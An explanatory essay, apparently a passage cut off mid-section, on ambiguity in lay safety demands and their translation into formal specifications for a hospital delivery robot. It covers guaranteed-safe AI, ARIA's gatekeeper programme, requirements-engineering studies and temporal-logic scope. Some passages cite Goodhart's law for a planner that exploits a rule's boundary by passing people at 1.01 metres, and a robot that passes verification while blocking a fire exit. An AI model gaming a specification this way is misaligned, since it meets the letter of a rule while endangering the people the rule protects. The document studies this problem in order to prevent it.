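# Ambiguity in everyday safety demands, and machine-generated questions that clarify them

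## From an everyday demand to a formal safety rule

A safety demand is an ordinary-language sentence by someone without formal training that says what a system must or must not do, such as "the lift must never move with its doors open". A specification is a formal rule that classifies every possible behaviour of a system as allowed or forbidden. Software can strictly check a design against a specification but not against an ordinary sentence, so somebody has to translate the demand into a specification. One demand usually has several reasonable translations, which allow different behaviour.

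Suppose a robot will carry medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards, and the nurses who will share the corridors with it demand "don't endanger anyone". Everyone on the ward understands the demand, but it puzzles the engineer who has to program the robot. Does brushing against a sleeve count as endangering someone? Does startling someone count? May the robot take any risk at all, given that avoiding all risk would mean staying on its charger and delivering no medicine?

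### What a proof covers

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose an ambitious way to use such formulas in their position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical AI system, because testers can miss a serious failure, and that developers should supply a quantitative guarantee. Their proposal has three parts.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system and its surroundings behave. For the robot, it would contain the floor plan, the robot's position and speed, and the people in the corridor with the ways they might move. Given a state and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because the modeller may not know some of the odds, such as how likely a visitor is to turn left. The specification is a formula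 that uses only the variables of the world model. The verifier is a program that checks whether the robot's policy (its rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed so far) satisfies the specification within the world model. At best, it proves that the probability of failure in the model is zero, or that it is no higher than a stated bound.

Such a proof can fail to protect people in two ways. One is an error in the world model, for which Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proven safe in the model meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a delivery of 1,000 steps with ε at one in ten thousand, that lower bound is only about 90 per cent.

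The other is a gap between the specification and what the nurses meant, and no comparable sum exists for it. The verifier checks only the formula, so it can prove that a robot never touches anybody even if that robot parks across a fire exit. Better planning can widen the gap. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, and warn that an easy stand-in for harm may match our judgements in normal conditions but diverge from them under optimisation. If the rule is "go slowly within one metre of a person", a robot that plans poorly will seldom exploit the boundary, but a good planner with a delivery time to beat will learn to pass people at full speed at a distance of 1.01 metres.

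### How much of the demand ends up in the formula

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of specifying safety in eight levels, by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The right-hand column applies these levels to the robot.

| Level | What serves as the specification | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The robot runs without a safety rule |
| 1 | A pool of human judges, who go by intuition and preference | Nurses watch the robot and pass or fail it |
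| 2 | Natural-language text that a black-box AI interprets | A language model vets each move against "don't endanger anyone" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few tractable properties | A speed limit near people |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | The same limit, with a trained network deciding what counts as a person |
| 5 | A specification composed of parts that AI writes and humans audit | Rules for corridors, lifts and wards that engineers have read clause by clause |
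| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties, at great effort | A full formal account of injury and its causes |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | Every wish of everyone in the building, for every situation |

Level 2 has the advantage of using the demand unaltered, but it leaves the language model to choose among the competing readings. The model may choose a different one each time, and nobody sees which. At Level 3, an engineer has to choose one reading and write it down, so others can object to it.

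The scale ranks specifications by how valuable they would be if achieved, without accounting for how likely that is. Control engineers routinely write specifications for collision avoidance and medical-device software. The task gets harder in more open settings, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that people disagree about edge cases of "harm". They also think it becomes somewhat easier when engineers specify the whole system instead of its parts. For example, nobody has a formula for recognising a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can write one for keeping a vehicle at a distance from pedestrians, or a robot at a distance from patients.

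Letting a language model write the formula would save work, but the formula may not have the right meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how researchers specify, verify and enforce safety for agents built on language models, and identifies specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from natural language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Language models generally get the grammar of such formal languages right, so a wrong formula looks as well formed as a right one. However, the benchmark tested planning tasks rather than safety demands, and the survey rates the evidence for seven of its nine main claims at its lowest grade of certainty.

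### Traces and the notation for them

A trace is a record of a system's states over time. If the robot logs its state once a second, a four-minute delivery gives a trace of 240 states. Each state includes the robot's position, speed, distance from every person nearby, and whether it is touching anyone. A trace either satisfies a specification or violates it.

Such rules are usually written in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. It is the most common formalism in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, used in 13 of the 38 studies. The rules below need only eight symbols. The letter p stands for a person, and dist(p) for that person's distance from the robot in metres.

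| Symbol | Read as | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| ∀ | for all | ∀p (dist(p) > 1): everyone is more than a metre away |
| ∃ | there exists | ∃p (dist(p) ≤ 1): someone is within a metre |
| ¬ | not | ¬moving: the robot is standing still |
| → | if … then | lift_full → waiting: if the lift is full, the robot waits |
| G | always | G (speed ≤ 1.5): the robot never exceeds 1.5 metres per second |
| F | eventually | F delivered: at some point the medicine arrives |
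| X | next | alarm → X ¬moving: if the alarm sounds now, the robot stands still one step later |
| U | until | locked U at_ward: the drawer stays locked until the robot reaches the ward, which it does reach |

Two conventions confuse newcomers. An if–then formula counts as true whenever its first half is false, so a robot that never meets a full lift satisfies the lift rule. And because deliveries end, the formulas must apply to finite traces, as in Dantas and colleagues' definition of safety for an agent's plan. G then covers every step through the last, F must come true by the last step, and X fails at the last step because nothing follows it.

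### Three readings of one demand

A reading is one way of understanding a demand, precise enough to write as a formula. Here are three for "don't endanger anyone".

The contact reading forbids touching people, ever:

∀p G ¬contact(p)

The speed reading requires the robot to go slowly whenever a person is within one metre:

G ((∃p (dist(p) ≤ 1)) → speed ≤ 0.3)

The probability reading puts a limit on the chance that somebody gets hurt during a delivery:

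P(F injury) ≤ 0.000001

The limits of 0.3 metres per second and one in a million are invented for this example and do not come from the nurses' sentence.

In one trace, the robot is rolling past a doorway at 0.2 metres per second when a visitor backs out and bumps it with an elbow. The bump leaves no bruise, and the robot completes its delivery. The contact reading rejects this trace, but the speed reading accepts it because the robot was slow the whole time that anyone was near. A trace that one reading accepts and another rejects is called a distinguishing trace, and it is much easier to discuss with a nurse than the formulas are. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by generating cases in which two candidate specifications differ.

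The elbow incident alone cannot settle whether the robot satisfies the probability reading, because one delivery without injury does not show that injuries are rarer than one in a million. Showing that requires considering the whole range of traces that the policy could produce in the world model. The formal definition in Dalrymple and colleagues allows this, because a specification there assigns a value between 0 and 1 to a policy together with a world model and need not evaluate individual traces. Comparing the probability reading with the other readings therefore requires comparing policies. For example, a robot that bumps an elbow every day but never hurts anyone passes the probability reading and fails the contact reading.

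The contact and speed readings can also accept a trace in which someone is hurt. For example, the robot stops abruptly across a corridor, and a porter running to an emergency swerves around it, falls and breaks a wrist. Both readings accept this trace because the robot never touched the porter and its speed was zero. If such falls happen more than once in a million deliveries, the policy fails the probability reading, provided the world model includes porters who run.

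Imposing all three readings to be safe may not work, because the contact reading may be impossible to satisfy. If the world model allows a visitor to walk into a stationary robot, as it should, then every policy, including never moving, has some trace that contains contact, and a verifier would reject every robot. The engineer therefore still has to choose among the readings, although the choice need not be final. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over them, where no single one is adequate.

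### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

The nurses' sentence falls short of a formula for more than one reason, and the reasons call for different repairs.

A demand is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct plausible readings. "Slow down for visitors and patients in wheelchairs" may cover all visitors or only those in wheelchairs. Each reading is perfectly clear, and the speaker most likely had one of them in mind, so asking should settle it. (Requirements engineers, who write down what software has to do, sort ambiguity into finer types.)

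A word is vague if it has borderline cases and no sharp limit. In "don't drive fast near patients", thirty centimetres is near and ten metres is not, but people hesitate at a metre and a half, even when they know the exact distance. The speaker may not have an exact limit in mind either. A formula needs a threshold, so somebody has to choose one that ordinary usage doesn't provide. Even a word that is clear today can become doubtful when an unforeseen kind of case turns up, which philosophers call open texture.

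Underspecification means that a needed value or condition is missing. "Slow down when a person is within one metre" has a sharp threshold and only one plausible structure, but it lacks the numerical speed an engineer needs. Some papers on formalization call a missing value "vagueness", which can confuse readers, because a speaker can often supply a missing value immediately but can rarely state exactly where "near" ends.

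"Don't endanger anyone" has all of these problems. It is ambiguous because "endanger" may refer to contact, speed or risk. If it refers to risk, meaning the probability of injury, the demand is also vague, because people will disagree over whether a scratch is an injury. And it doesn't specify an acceptable probability.

### Who wants lay people's demands in formal rules

Dalrymple and colleagues do not think engineers alone should choose which reading a specification adopts. Their definition of a guaranteed-safe system requires the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, ideally decided through collective deliberation. They also count it as an advantage that outsiders and regulators can inspect and contest a written specification, which they cannot do with a training procedure that a company keeps private.

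The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, funded work on the idea. Its £59 million programme aimed to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check the actions of other AI systems against a world model and a specification. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA's call for proposals of 15 October, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams from the economic, social, legal and political sciences, for up to 18 months. ARIA wanted tools to help diverse groups deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk, bargaining methods for cases in which people's goals and risk tolerances cannot be reconciled, and ways to elicit societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. Such a curve could supply the number missing from the probability reading.

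ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists six funded teams. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick is working on how to aggregate people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya at the AI & Democracy Foundation is working on deliberative specifications. Deliberation produces sentences, but many of the aggregation methods that the call mentions start from formal specifications or numerical preferences. Between the two, somebody has to decide which formula each sentence stands for, a step that is easy to overlook. A group can vote on "don't endanger anyone" without noticing that its members have different formulas in mind.

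The programme has since changed course. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so paying a dedicated team to build specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. His successor confirmed the new plan in May 2026. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that the £18 million once meant for machine learning now goes to tools for modelling and proof. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and she makes cybersecurity the first field of application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a call, opened on 4 September 2026, for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

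The interest in ordinary people's demands survived the change, at least on paper. Ammann keeps one strand of work on eliciting and aggregating preferences, and another on helping people to articulate what they want and to audit the resulting specifications using edge cases and counterexamples. She argues that auditing matters because, as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which humans must still understand. Her list of possible applications includes robots that operate among people and healthcare delivery. But the first systems to get proofs will be software whose security properties specialists can state themselves, so the harder test, in which the demand comes from someone such as a nurse, will come later.

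## What requirements engineers mean by ambiguity, and how much damage it does

Requirements engineers routinely turn lay people's demands into something a machine can follow, and they work mostly from plain prose. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) cites a survey of businesses that needed software, in which 71.8 per cent of the documents available for analysis were in ordinary language and 5.3 per cent in a formalized one. The handbook is for people who draft software requirements or legal contracts, since both kinds of text have to be precise and anticipate every contingency.

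### The kinds of ambiguity

Berry and colleagues distinguish four broad classes of linguistic ambiguity (lexical, syntactic, semantic and pragmatic) and also discuss vagueness and language error. The table illustrates all six with invented demands about the hospital robot.

| Kind | Source of the doubt | Demand | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word has several meanings | "The robot must not charge in the corridor" | It must not rush, or it must not recharge its battery there |
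| Syntactic | The words group in more than one way | "Don't approach patients with sharp instruments" | Avoid patients who hold such things, or carry none when approaching a patient |
| Semantic | The grammar is settled but the logical form is not | "Every robot must answer to a nurse" | One nurse for the whole fleet, or possibly a different nurse for each robot |
| Pragmatic | The meaning depends on the context | "Robots must avoid patients when they are unsteady" | When the robots are unsteady, or when the patients are |
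| Vagueness | A word has borderline cases | "Give way promptly" | Half a second is prompt and ten seconds is not, but two seconds is doubtful |
| Language error | The writer made a mistake in grammar or usage | "Every robot must have their stop button" | A button on each robot, or one button for all of them |

One sentence can fall under several of these headings, and some subtypes are easy to overlook. Some words are lexically ambiguous because they can describe either what something is doing now or what it is able to do. "Keep fast robots off the children's ward" might ban every model capable of high speed, or only a robot that is moving fast at the time. Syntactic ambiguity includes uncertainty about how "and" and "or" group conditions. "Stop if a child is near and the drawer is open or the floor is wet" can mean "(child near and drawer open) or floor wet", in which case the robot must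 stop on a wet floor even when no child is near. It can also mean "child near and (drawer open or floor wet)", in which case the robot may drive on. Semantic ambiguity often comes from scope, which is how much of the sentence a word such as "every", "a" or "not" governs.

Vagueness differs from generality. "Staff" is a general word that covers both surgeons and porters, and a nurse who says "let staff pass" need not have either in mind. Anyone who needs more detail can ask for it, but more facts do not help with a vague word such as "near" or "promptly".

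Language errors cause trouble mainly when writer and reader follow different rules. Berry and colleagues hold that "only" belongs directly before the words it restricts. By that rule, "the robot must only stop for patients" means that it must stop and do nothing else, such as sounding a horn. Most people would take it to mean that the robot must stop for patients and nobody else. A strict writer and a careless reader, or the reverse, may therefore misunderstand each other, and such pairs are probably common. Ribeiro (2016), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, counted web-search results for "only" with five common verbs and found it before the verb 6.7 times as often as after it.

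Many requirements engineers also use "ambiguity" for missing information. Berry and colleagues repeat Gause and Weinberg's example of a request for a way to protect a small group of people from a hostile environment. An igloo, a Bavarian castle and a space station would all satisfy it. Strictly speaking, the request is underspecified rather than ambiguous, because it omits the cost, materials and surroundings.

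### Settling on one reading without noticing

Readers mostly miss these ambiguities in practice, even though they look obvious in a table, because a reader assumes the first meaning that comes to mind is the only one. Berry and colleagues call this unconscious disambiguation, and they report that Gause counts it among the five most important sources of failure in requirements.

Berry and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with a requirement that pumps shut off if the water level in a tank stays above 100 metres for more than four seconds. The level might be the mean over the four seconds, the median, the root mean square (a kind of average that gives more weight to high values) or the minimum. The engineers who built the system assumed the minimum without noticing that they had made a choice. But the tank had large, rapid waves. Every trough that dipped below 100 metres broke the condition,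 so the water could become dangerously high while the pumps kept running. Berry and colleagues admit that they also assumed the minimum and saw no ambiguity when they first read the sentence. Nobody had told them about the waves, and in still water all four readings are equivalent.

A similar rule for the robot might be "stop if someone stays within a metre for more than two seconds". Suppose a patient shuffles beside it, swaying so that her distance from it varies between 0.7 and 1.1 metres every second. The robot never stops for her if the rule requires every measurement to be under a metre, but it does stop if the rule requires only the average distance to be under a metre.

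The better way to find such a problem is to ask readers what a sentence means and compare their answers. Asking whether the sentence is clear will not expose it, because a reader who sees only one meaning will sincerely answer yes. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) observe that customers and developers can disagree about a requirement without knowing it. Davis, whose test Berry and colleagues describe, proposed giving a sentence to ten people and treating it as probably ambiguous if they interpret it in more than one way.

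A small panel of readers can easily miss a minority interpretation of a sentence, and even after ten people have read it, an eleventh may find a new one. If one person in ten would understand the sentence differently from the rest, the probability that three independent readers all give the majority interpretation is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. With ten readers, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

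A reader can also explain their interpretation to the person who wrote the sentence, who can usually spot a misreading at once. Berry and colleagues think that this and comparing readers' interpretations are perhaps the most effective ways to find ambiguities, although both take more effort than the alternatives.

### Harmful and harmless ambiguity

Nearly all prose would be faulty if every sentence with two possible meanings counted as a problem. Berry and colleagues say that no specification is free of ambiguity, because someone will always understand it differently. A specification is useful if enough of the relevant people understand it well enough.

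Chantree and colleagues (2006), in *Identifying nocuous ambiguities in natural language requirements*, turned this idea into a test. They call an ambiguity nocuous, or harmful, if readers interpret the text differently, and innocuous if readers agree despite the other possible meanings. A researcher shows the same passage to several judges, collects their interpretations, and sets how much agreement is needed to call the ambiguity innocuous. Whether an ambiguity is harmful therefore depends on the readers as well as the text. "Handover" may be harmless among nurses, who all take it to mean the change of shift, but harmful once an engineer joins them and takes it to mean the robot handing over medicines.

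de Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, provide data that show how far the two counts can differ. They took 102 of the 279 requirements for a large data-processing system, written in Dutch, and examined them in three ways. A computer parser found more than one grammatical structure in 94 of them and could not parse another seven. On average it found 33 structures per requirement, although it stopped counting at 50. Two reviewers with a checklist based on the handbook marked 82 as ambiguous. Finally, three experienced professionals each wrote down what they thought every requirement meant, and then compared notes. They agreed on 36, had two interpretations of 41, and had three different interpretations of 25.

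The checklist reviewers found vagueness most often, in 58 requirements, followed by language errors, in 32. Unclear scope and unclear phrase attachment, which get much of the attention in textbooks, each appeared in fewer than ten.

The checklist reviewers reported ambiguity in 28 requirements that the three professionals all understood the same way. By the test of Chantree and colleagues, those ambiguities look harmless, but the professionals may have agreed only roughly. One of these requirements was for an overview of old and new values "with difference percentages", which all three took to mean the change between the two values as a percentage. De Bruijn and Dekkers point out that a formula would also have to specify whether to divide by the old value or the new one. A rise from 80 to 100 is 25 per cent of the old value but 20 per cent of the new one. Readers who agree on what a sentence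 means can still disagree about the formula, so a low rate of disagreement among readers does not guarantee a safe translation into logic.

### What a misunderstanding can bring out

A misunderstanding in conversation can be useful if someone notices it, whereas a reader of a finished document may have nobody to ask. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) examines 34 interviews between customers and requirements analysts, in which the requirements were still unwritten ideas. Ferrari and colleagues came to think that ambiguity can often help analysts discover tacit knowledge, although it is usually seen as hindering the transfer of knowledge. By tacit knowledge they mean anything that the customer knows but, for whatever reason, does not pass on.

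Suppose a nurse says "keep the robot out of the way at handover". The engineer thinks she means handing over medicines, which the robot can hardly do while keeping out of the way, and looks puzzled. The nurse explains that she meant the change of shift, when two teams fill the corridor and porters tend to move beds. She would not otherwise have thought to mention the beds, which matter more to the robot's safety than the meaning of "handover".

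An engineer can misunderstand a client without realising it and write down the wrong meaning. *Ambiguity cues in requirements elicitation interviews* (Ferrari and Gnesi, 2016) singles out this case as particularly dangerous. It also seems to be common. *Interview review* (Ferrari and Gnesi, 2018) reports that reviewers who went over interviews afterwards found a considerable number of undetected ambiguities, each possibly a missed chance to learn something. Tjong, Hartley and Berry recommend asking the client about an ambiguity detected in the client's document, because a reader who sees one plausible meaning tends to believe that she has understood.

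### How often ambiguity has caused trouble

All this advice is useful only if ambiguity does enough damage to be worth removing. Three groups of researchers tested whether it does, and each found little damage.

De Bruijn and Dekkers studied a data-processing system that 80 people had worked on for a total of over 40,000 hours, against an estimate of 10,000. The project collapsed in May 2009, after an independent test team had found more than 100 blocking issues. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of them. De Bruijn and Dekkers read the 109 urgent issues that concerned the requirements, picked out five that ambiguity seemed to have caused, added 35 at random, and traced the cause of all 40. They blamed ambiguity only if the software met one valid reading of the requirement, the testers had rejected it based on another, the testers were not objecting only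 to a design choice that was the contractor's to make, and clearer wording would have prevented the dispute.

One issue out of 40 met those conditions. The requirement said that batch programs should finish "within a reasonable time frame", and the contractor never learned what the customer would accept. Improving the speed took about 550 hours, roughly 2 per cent of the overrun. The most common cause, with 27 issues, was that the contractor had built something wrong and admitted it.

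In *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*, Philippo, Heijstek, Kruiswijk and colleagues (2013) found no correlation between ambiguity in the requirements and project success across 40 industrial projects. According to Ribeiro, they also attributed only three of 100 defects in one successful project to ambiguity, and thought those three cheap to repair. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because with 40 projects a correlation below about 0.3 would not reach the usual level of statistical significance. The study could therefore have missed a moderate effect. Teams with unclear documents may also take more trouble to clarify them, which would hide the effect. The paper lists nine factors that raise or reduce the risk from ambiguity.

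Ribeiro objected to the random sampling of defects because it might miss an expensive ambiguity if such ambiguities are rare. This objection has less force against de Bruijn and Dekkers, who read all 109 urgent issues before sampling. Ribeiro's own study looked for the ambiguities most likely to survive discussion, the ones that people generally do not notice, such as a misplaced "only", a doubtful pronoun or an unclear plural. The requirements documents of three completed projects averaged about one such ambiguity per 15 pages, ranging from one in about three pages to one in 56. Ribeiro then showed each project's chief requirements engineer the ambiguities likely to do the most damage. None had caused expensive damage. The engineers had not noticed the ambiguities, but they all seemed to have understood them in the same way.

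*The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications* (Ribeiro and Berry, 2020) describes this design as an attempt to falsify the two earlier results. The study instead supported them, which is more striking because Berry had co-written the handbook. The study is clearly limited, though, because all three projects had succeeded and came from one company with a reputation for thorough requirements work, and the chief engineers had time to review only a few ambiguities.

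### Does the result carry over to formulas?

In these projects, developers questioned customers, and testers filed complaints, so a misreading had many chances to surface. A verifier, however, takes the formula as given, so a wrong reading remains in it throughout the proof.

The project that de Bruijn and Dekkers studied partly supports this. The contractor knew from the start that the requirements were unclear and spent 180 hours on workshops with the customer to clarify them. Better evidence comes from the 27 issues that the contractor had accepted as its own mistakes. De Bruijn and Dekkers re-examined 13 of these and found that nine had no requirement behind them. The testers had asked for something sensible, and the contractor had agreed without much discussion that it should be there. A verifier cannot add a missing requirement in this way, which is why the robot that parks across a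 fire exit could pass.

The engineers in Ribeiro's study read the ambiguous requirements the same way without having noticed the ambiguities, so discussion cannot explain their agreement. Ribeiro attributes it to their shared knowledge of the company's norms and business processes. The failed Dutch project also fits this explanation. Its testers worked from the original document and had little contact with the developers, yet the two groups rarely clashed over what a requirement meant. Shared background probably protected these projects at least as much as discussing particular sentences did, although years of working together may have created that background.

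The risk of misreading the nurses' demand therefore depends a good deal on who writes the formula. An engineer who has spent years on the wards may translate "let staff pass" correctly without asking anyone. An engineer who has never worked in a hospital lacks that knowledge, and a language model may know only about hospitals in general and nothing about this one. The studies of software projects mainly compared software professionals' readings with one another, so they do not cover this case.

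De Bruijn and Dekkers's method and Ribeiro's also miss cases where developers and testers all misunderstand the customer in the same way, because both methods count an ambiguity as damaging only if the technical people understood it differently from one another. In the water pump case, for example, the engineers and the people who wrote the handbook independently settled on the same dangerous reading, and only somebody who knew about the waves could have corrected them.

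Clearer wording helps, but engineers still need to go back to the speaker. De Bruijn and Dekkers rewrote five of the ambiguous requirements by the handbook's rules, which took half a day and raised the average length from 25 words to 46. The three professionals then agreed on four of the five, but still disagreed on the last because of a vague word. The rewriting achieved this agreement by imposing particular solutions that the customer had not asked for, and nobody checked whether the new sentences expressed what the customer wanted. An engineer who writes a formula for the nurses can make the same mistake, even though the formula is more precise. The formula may also remain open to interpretation because, as *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering* notes, it can be unclear which things in the world an expression denotes. For instance, the contact reading does not specify whether bumping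 a wheelchair counts as contact with the patient in it.

De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that a visibly poor document can do some good because it makes people ask questions, and that readers would trust a document that looked well written more and question it less. They did not test this. If they are right, formal specifications are especially likely to go unquestioned, since they look exact and most of the people whose safety depends on them cannot read them.

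## How "every", "not", "must" and "always" change a rule's meaning

A demand can have two readings even when everyone agrees on what each word means. "A nurse must supervise every robot" can mean that one nurse supervises all the robots, if "a" has the wider scope, or that each robot has a supervising nurse, possibly a different one, if "every" does. Similarly, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 if the addition comes first and 14 if the multiplication does. Mathematicians have a convention that settles the order of operations, but English has none that settles scope, so whoever writes the demand as a formula has to choose the order of the symbols.

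### "Every" and "a"

Let sup(n, r) mean that nurse n supervises robot r. The two readings use the same symbols in a different order.

One nurse for all: ∃n ∀r sup(n, r)

A nurse for each: ∀r ∃n sup(n, r)

Suppose three robots are running, and each is watched only by the nurse on its own ward. The second reading is then true and the first is false. If a single nurse at a desk watches all three on a screen, both are true, because someone who supervises every robot supervises each of them. The first reading therefore entails the second, meaning that the second is true whenever the first is, but the second doesn't entail the first. Logicians call the first reading stronger because it rules out more situations, but that doesn't make it safer. The nurse at the desk can stop two robots from meeting in a narrow corridor, but when she is called away, nobody is watching any of them.

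Plural nouns cause the same trouble. In a 2005 magazine column, Berry and Kamsties discussed the sentence "All of the lights in any room have a single on-off switch", which could mean a separate switch for each light or a shared one for the room. To express the first meaning, they recommended "each light in any room has a single on-off switch". They admitted in IEEE Software's *Letters* (2006) that this wording fails, after Bob McCloskey, a computer scientist who had written the readings out in logic, pointed out that a light can have a single switch and still share it. Berry had used versions of the example since 1991, and no client or audience had noticed the problem. A hospital that asks for "a single stop button" for each robot could likewise end up with one button that halts the whole fleet, unless it specifies that each robot must have its own.

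Their letter also compares "students take 5 classes" each term with "students take hundreds of classes". The grammar is identical, and readers need to know something about universities to tell that the first number is per student and the second is a total. An engineer may lack the equivalent knowledge for a rule such as "robots may pass the children's ward at most 20 times a day". With six robots, the rule could allow either 20 or 120 passes a day in total. Attempto Controlled English, a restricted form of English in which each sentence has only one meaning, originally banned plurals for this reason.

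Berry and Kamsties had earlier raised concerns about "all", "each", "none", "always" and "never". A University of Waterloo page on their work cites Rupp and Goetz's observation that some requirements containing these words are dangerous because they are usually untrue. The dangerous ones all describe how the world is rather than how it should be. For example, "All visitors keep behind the yellow line" describes what visitors do, and sooner or later one will step over it. If an engineer puts that sentence into the world model, the proof no longer covers a visitor who crosses the line.

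### "Not"

"All exits must not be blocked" has these two readings:

None blocked: ∀e ¬blocked(e)

Not all blocked: ¬∀e blocked(e)

In a corridor with an east exit and a west exit, a robot parked across the east one violates "none blocked" but satisfies "not all blocked". The first rule entails the second as long as the corridor has an exit. If it has none, "none blocked" is true because there is nothing to block, and "not all blocked" is false. If a modeller forgets to enter the exits in the world model, a verifier would therefore approve every robot under the first rule and reject every robot under the second.

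The stronger reading can also rule out more than the speaker expects. If a robot delivers medicines from a hospital pharmacy and its only route to one ward goes through a fire door, it blocks that door for a few seconds on each trip. A rule that no exit may ever be blocked would stop the robot from delivering medicines to that ward.

### "Always"

"An exit must always be free" depends on whether "an exit" or "always" comes first.

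The same exit throughout: ∃e G free(e)

Some exit at each moment: G ∃e free(e)

A robot that alternates between blocking the east exit for a minute and the west exit for a minute satisfies the second formula but violates the first. Again, the first entails the second. The weaker rule poorly protects a visitor who is 40 seconds' walk from the way out, since the exit that was free when she set off may be blocked when she arrives. The stronger rule keeps robots away from one particular door day and night, even while cleaners need to use the other. A third rule, between the two in strength, requires that at each moment some exit is free and will stay free for the next 60 seconds. The ward's staff may well want that rule, although no reordering of the words in the demand produces it.

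Words for sequence, such as "followed by", can also leave unclear which moment a rule applies to. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses small language models to translate requirements into linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard logic with the operators G, F, X and U. The paper gives three readings of "every request is followed by a grant". The table applies each reading to a stop button that a nurse presses once, at second 10.

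| When the grant must come | Formula for the stop button | When the robot may be stationary to comply |
|---|---|---|
| In the same step | G (press → stopped) | At second 10 |
| In the next step | G (press → X stopped) | At second 11 |
| In the strict future | G (press → X F stopped) | At second 11 or any later second |

The next-step reading entails the strict-future reading. The same-step reading entails neither of them, since a robot may be stationary at second 10 and moving ever after, and neither of them entails it. Andresel and colleagues say that each reading can be right or wrong, depending on what the writer meant. For a stop button, the strict-future reading would be a bad choice because it sets no deadline, so a robot could drive on for three minutes, halt at its destination and still comply.

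The strict-future formula also lets a single grant satisfy any number of earlier requests. This works when someone presses a stop button five times, but not when five patients each request medicine, because one delivery is not enough for all of them.

### "Must" together with "if"

In "if someone is in the corridor, the robot must stop", the word "must" can apply to the whole conditional or only to its second half. Let c stand for "someone is in the corridor at three o'clock", s for "the robot stops at three o'clock", and O for "it is obligatory that". Under a common definition, O A is true when A holds in every acceptable course of events.

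An obligation covering the whole conditional: O (c → s)

A conditional obligation: c → O s

Suppose a physiotherapist has booked the corridor at three for a patient's walking practice, and a robot is due there at the same time. If the practice goes ahead, c is true, and the conditional obligation implies that the robot must stop. The other reading only forbids the combination of a person in the corridor and a moving robot. The ward can comply by stopping the robot or by moving the practice to half past three, so the timetable alone doesn't imply that the robot must stop. If the patient is already halfway along the corridor, her presence is unavoidable, and the robot must stop on this reading too.

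Suppose the robot's brakes have failed and it cannot stop. If the obligation covers the whole conditional, the corridor is empty in every acceptable course of events, so the staff have a duty to keep people out. The conditional obligation creates no such duty. It means only that if somebody is there, the robot ought to stop, even though it can't.

Neither reading entails the other. The timetable case satisfies only the first. Conversely, suppose the corridor will in fact be empty at three. The conditional obligation is then true by default, even if the hospital's rules would have allowed the robot to drive through a crowd.

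A specification that judges traces has no symbol for "must", because the whole formula is what must hold. An engineer would write either reading as G (person_in_corridor → ¬moving), and the difference would disappear. That does no harm if the formula stands alone. It matters if another rule depends on whether a duty existed, such as "log every occasion on which the robot was required to stop". (People who say "must" usually also allow for exceptions that they leave unsaid, which is a separate problem.)

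### A limit on chance

The two readings of "at most a 0.1 per cent chance of hurting anyone" can differ by a factor of several hundred if the period is a year, even though this demand sounds more exact than the others.

A limit on each person's risk: ∀p P(F injured(p)) ≤ 0.001

A limit on the chance that anybody is hurt: P(F ∃p injured(p)) ≤ 0.001

Suppose 1,000 people use the corridors, each with an independent 0.1 per cent risk of injury. This meets the first limit, but the chance that at least one person is hurt is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To meet the second limit, the hospital would have to reduce each person's risk to about one in a million.

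Meeting the second limit guarantees meeting the first, because the chance that a particular patient is hurt cannot exceed the chance that somebody is. The gap between those two chances depends on how injuries are correlated. If the only hazard is a battery fire that would injure all 1,000 people at once, and it has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, both limits hold. If the hospital withdraws the robots after the first injury, so that no two people can be hurt in the same year, the 1,000 individual risks of 0.1 per cent add up to 100 per cent, and someone is certain to be hurt. The expected number of injuries is one in all three cases.

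A patient deciding whether to walk down the corridor cares about the first limit, and a hospital director who has to answer for any accident cares about the second. The second limit allows each person less risk as the hospital grows. With 10,000 people at equal and independent risk, each would be allowed only about one chance in ten million. The second limit also treats a fire that injures everybody the same as an accident that injures one person. A societal risk curve of the kind ARIA asked for would distinguish them.

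Scope also matters for time. If the 0.1 per cent applies to each delivery and the deliveries are independent, the chance of at least one injury in 1,000 deliveries is again 63 per cent.

### Why the stronger reading is not a safe default

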